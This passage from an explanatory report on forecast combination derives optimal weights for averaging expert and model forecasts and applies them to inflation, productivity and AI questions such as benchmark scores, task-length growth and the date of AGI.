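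Only the inflation and world politics cases show how the experts' advantage over a fixed rule changed with the horizon, and their results differ. Tetlock and colleagues also found that specialists outperformed generalists on nuclear weapons but never on borders, where squared errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with the horizon. An early advantage might therefore be a sign that experts' knowledge stays useful at longer horizons, but the economists' early advantage on inflation didn't last. None of the AI cases can show which pattern AI forecasts follow.

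### The weight that minimises squared error

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts, meaning forecasts that are right on average. Suppose the experts' forecast gets weight $w$ and the model's gets $1-w$. The error of the combination is then $w$ times the experts' error plus $1-w$ times the model's. If the typical sizes of the two errors are $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_M$, and their correlation is $\rho$, the expected squared error is

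$$V = w^2\sigma_E^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_M^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_E\sigma_M$$

As $w$ changes, $V$ traces a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

$$2w\sigma_E^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_M^2 + 2(1-2w)\rho\sigma_E\sigma_M = 0$$

Solving for $w$ gives the experts' best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_M^2 - \rho\sigma_E\sigma_M}{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_M^2 - 2\rho\sigma_E\sigma_M}$$

If the errors are equally large, the weight is 0.5 whatever the correlation. If the experts' error is less than $\rho$ times the model's, the weight exceeds 1, and in practice the forecaster should ignore the model.

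The next table applies the formula to the inflation errors that Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir published. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 and uses mean absolute error as the typical error size. For the current quarter and the 20-rate median, for example, the weight is (1.45² − 0.5 × 0.89 × 1.45) ÷ (0.89² + 1.45² − 0.89 × 1.45), or 0.91.

| Quarter | Rule | Experts' error | Rule's error | Experts' weight | Error of the combination |
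|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Median of the last 20 rates | 0.89 | 1.45 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Current | Latest value | 0.89 | 1.81 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Fifth | Median of the last 20 rates | 1.49 | 1.48 | 0.49 | 1.29 |
| Fifth | Latest value | 1.49 | 2.03 | 0.79 | 1.44 |

For the fifth quarter, the experts' weight is 0.49 against the 20-rate median and 0.79 against the latest value, which are both no-change rules. Refining the correlation would matter less than choosing between these rules. For correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, the weight stays at 0.49 or 0.50 against the median and ranges from 0.71 to 0.95 against the latest value. The median is more accurate and also produces the better combination, so using the latest value because it is the customary benchmark makes the forecast less accurate.

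The combined error of 1.29 is probably too low. Neither the economists' forecasts nor the 20-rate median could account for a shock like the collapse of late 2008 more than a year ahead, so their errors may be more closely correlated than the table assumes. At a correlation of 0.9, the combined error would be 1.45, only slightly lower than that of either forecast alone, though the best weight would still be close to a half.

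The weight can also be read as the share of the experts' departure from the model that a forecaster should keep. If a trend gives 10 and experts say 14, a weight of 0.5 keeps half of their adjustment and gives 12. The growth and inflation forecasts that Halperin and Mazlish studied suggest a similar share at six to ten years. When one of those forecasts was unusual, a forecaster should have kept a little over half of its distance from its usual level.

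The formula doesn't help when both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, as they were for most of the technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have to estimate the error sizes and the correlation from past forecasts, and the gain over a plain average is often tiny. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces Bates and Granger's original example, in which two statistical models forecast airline passenger miles for each month of 1953. The models' mean squared errors were 196 and 188, and a plain average of their forecasts had an error of 150.0. The monthly errors imply a correlation of 0.56 and best weights of 0.48 and 0.52. Even with hindsight, those weights would have reduced the error only to 149.9.

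Estimated weights can also do worse than equal ones. Liu and Vasnev combined the unemployment forecasts of six members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using weights estimated from earlier forecasts. The combined forecast had a 3% larger squared error than the plain average.

For two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated weight is about $0.87/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent past forecasts. With ten past forecasts, the standard error is 0.27, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Estimating the weight beats a plain average only if the true best weight is further from 0.5 than this standard error, which with ten past forecasts requires one side's errors to be about a quarter smaller than the other's. Collecting ten independent forecasts at a ten-year horizon would take a century.

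Task length is an extreme case because there is only one outcome from which to set the weight. The expert panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours at 80% success, while extrapolating a four-month doubling time gave 6.4 hours. Using the logarithms of the forecast errors and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the experts a weight of 0.12 if the outcome is 5 hours and 0.72 if it is 4.5 hours. A half-hour difference shouldn't determine which forecast gets more weight.

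*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier work showing that estimated weights are often further from the true best weights than equal weights are. Estimated weights also go out of date when the process being forecast changes. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, therefore recommends a simple average when there is little past data or the process has shifted. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard accuracy tests can't detect a difference between estimated and equal weights even when there is one.

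Equal weights are a poor choice when one forecast is clearly worse. If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a plain average beats the better forecast only when the other's error is less than about 1.3 times as large. For fifth-quarter inflation, using the latest value as the forecast gives an error 1.36 times as large as the economists', so averaging the two equally would be slightly worse than using the economists' forecast alone.

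When results arrive quickly, correcting for the last error can help more than adjusting the weights. Liu and Vasnev added half of the previous quarter's error to the average unemployment forecast, which cut its squared error by 49%. But in a longer sample that included the pandemic, the same correction made the typical error 16% larger, because it carried huge errors forward into the next quarter. The correction also isn't available for a ten-year forecast, because the most recent forecast with a known error was made at least a decade ago.

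### Combining probabilities and dates

For a single event, a forecaster can average the probabilities. If experts say 30% and the base rate is 10%, equal weights give 20%. The same method works for a range of outcomes. Suppose experts forecast growth of 2% and a model's forecast is 4%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The equal mixture has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, because it includes the gap between the two forecasts as well as the uncertainty in each.

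As Wang and colleagues explain, this extra width helps when the original forecasts are overconfident, as economists' forecasts beyond a year tend to be. It makes well-calibrated forecasts too cautious.

The centre and the width of a forecast can also come from different sources. In one example from Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, a statistical model forecast inflation in early 2008, taking its most likely value from the economists' replies and its upside risk from the spread of the last 20 rates. Its median was 3.7%, compared with 2.9% for the economists and 3.3% for past rates, and inflation turned out to be 4.7%. That example favours the method, but over the whole period this kind of processing didn't change how the economists compared with the simple rule.

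Past errors give a more direct estimate of the width. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, used them for German growth forecasts. For a forecast made in mid-September, the range with an 80% chance of containing the outcome extends about 0.35 percentage points either side of the forecast for the current year and 2 points for the next. They had only two or three past errors for each horizon, so they also used errors from neighbouring horizons. A forecaster could likewise use errors from AI forecasts made 10 and 14 months ahead to estimate the range for one made 12 months ahead, but not for one made ten years ahead.

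Forecasts of an exponentially growing quantity miss by multiples rather than fixed amounts, so their logarithms should be averaged. Giving equal weight to forecasts of 3.4 and 6.4 hours then yields 4.7 hours.

Because an event might never happen, it is better to average the forecasts' probabilities for each year and then read off the date than to average the dates directly. The table combines the expert panel's AGI forecast with the model based on years without success, which starts in 1956 with a first-year chance of 1 in 300.

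| Chance of AGI | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Years without success | 3% | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| Equal weights | 12% | 23% | 35% | 48% |
| Experts' weight of 0.8 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

The panel's probability reaches 50% in about 2057 and the model's in 2395. Averaging those dates gives 2226, but averaging the probabilities with equal weight gives a 48% chance before 2100. The average date is so late because the model's median is so far off, even though the two forecasts differ mainly about this century.

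### When an outside-view model should overrule experts

Equal weights are a sensible default when there is some reason to trust both forecasts. An outside-view model should get more than half the weight only if it passes four tests.

- The forecaster specified it in advance. This includes the rule, the data, the starting point and the fitting window. The 20-rate median for inflation would have failed this test in 1995, because nobody had picked it beforehand.
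- It has a record at that horizon. Lunsford and West tested simple economic models at 10 and 25 years, and Nagy and colleagues tested cost trends on decades of data. A record at one year says little about ten, because small mistakes in a growth rate accumulate.
- The process has been stable. A rule that fits the past can fail badly after a break, although experts may fail too.
- The experts name no break with evidence. A law that has passed or a factory under construction counts as evidence, but a general feeling that progress must slow down doesn't.

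A break is not always a reason to favour the experts. British productivity growth slowed after the 2008 financial crisis. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, based its forecasts on average past growth and its own judgment. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a statistical model whose errors up to five years ahead were on average more than 75% smaller than the office's, and 84% smaller at the longest horizon. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the formula would have given the official forecast no weight if those proportions had been known in advance. Experts can also fail to act on a change they can see coming, as the economists in Kishor's comparison did with the internet.

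The tests will sometimes reject a rule that would have worked. In 1997, the average of US productivity growth since 1947 failed the stability test because growth had been slow for 23 years, yet that average gave a better forecast than the experts. The tests also come from the same cases they seem to explain, so they need checking against new cases.

### Weights for three AI questions

The formula can't give reliable weights for AI, because nobody has enough data on the past errors of both experts and a suitable rule. The ranges below are judgments that start from equal weights and move towards whichever forecast the tests favour.

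| Question | Outside-view model | Experts' weight (judgment) | Measured | Also judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score in one year | Continued trend in the odds of success | 0.4–0.7 | Past scores; forecasters' average miss of 10 points on four benchmarks in 2025 | The trend's typical error; the correlation; the maximum score |
| Task length in three years | Constant doubling time over a stated window | 0.3–0.7 | Past task lengths and doubling times | Both sides' three-year errors; the correlation; the choice of window |
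| Date of AGI | Years without success | 0.8–1 | Seventy years without AGI | The first-year chance; the experts' accuracy; the correlation |

A simple rule is best suited to forecasting a benchmark score one year ahead, because a forecaster can write the rule down today and the outcome will be known soon. If the rule predicts no change, people should get all the weight, since their average error in 2025 was a third as large. If the rule extends a trend in the odds, it is reasonable to start by weighting the trend and the experts equally, because nobody has measured how such a trend would have done on the same benchmarks. The experts' share should rise towards 0.7 if the benchmark is only months old, or if they can point to a newly announced model or to flawed questions that limit the score. It should fall towards 0.4 if there are several years of scores and the experts' main argument is that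 the tasks are hard, an argument that misled people about Cybench in 2025.

The exact weight often matters little when the two forecasts are close. If experts forecast 88% and the trend gives 94%, raising the experts' weight from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the combined forecast from about 92% to 90%.

Extrapolating task length three years ahead passes fewer tests. A forecaster can specify the trend in advance, but METR first published the measure in 2025, so no three-year forecast of it has come due. As a rough check, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a task length of about 4 minutes. If that had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 5 hours by November 2026, and if it had doubled every four months, about 140 hours. The best model reached about 40 hours, so the slower rate gives a figure too low by a factor of about eight, and the faster rate gives one too high by a factor of more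 than three. Nobody could have made either forecast in 2023, so this check only suggests how large the errors might be.

The process may not have been stable either, since the doubling time has shortened. Using only data since 2024 accounts for that change, but leaves a record only about as long as the forecast horizon. With a record that short, about half of the expected squared error would come from misjudging the growth rate, if task length behaves like technology costs.

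Forty hours grows to about 1,400 in three years if it doubles every seven months, and to about 20,000 if it doubles every four. If experts expect the slower rate, as they in effect did for 2026, and the model uses the faster one, giving the experts a weight of 0.7 produces a forecast of about 3,200 hours, and a weight of 0.3 produces about 9,200. Lowering the experts' weight from 0.7 to 0.3 therefore multiplies the forecast by about three, while shortening the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies it by about 14.

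Such a forecast may also be impossible to score. Open Philanthropy warns that reliable measurements of a quantity can stop before a long-range forecast comes due. Timing people on tasks that take thousands of hours would take years, so METR would have to rely on estimates. A forecaster who wants a checkable answer should also predict something that will still be measurable in 2029.

Extrapolating from the count of failed years shouldn't overrule experts on the date of AGI, because this method has no record of successfully forecasting comparable inventions decades ahead and leaves out how capable AI has become. Experts get a high weight because the extrapolation is weak, not because they have demonstrated skill at such forecasts. The extrapolation gets the remaining 0 to 0.2 in case the experts share a mistake.

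Within that range, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving moves from about 2057 to 2065. If we replaced the count of failed years with the world-output model, and treated its median of 2047 for explosive growth as an AGI date, the 50% date would move to about 2053 instead. The two models move the date in opposite directions, which is the reference-class problem again. The choice of experts can matter even more. Ege Erdil's median for full automation, a more demanding milestone, is 2040, which is 17 years before the panel's date.
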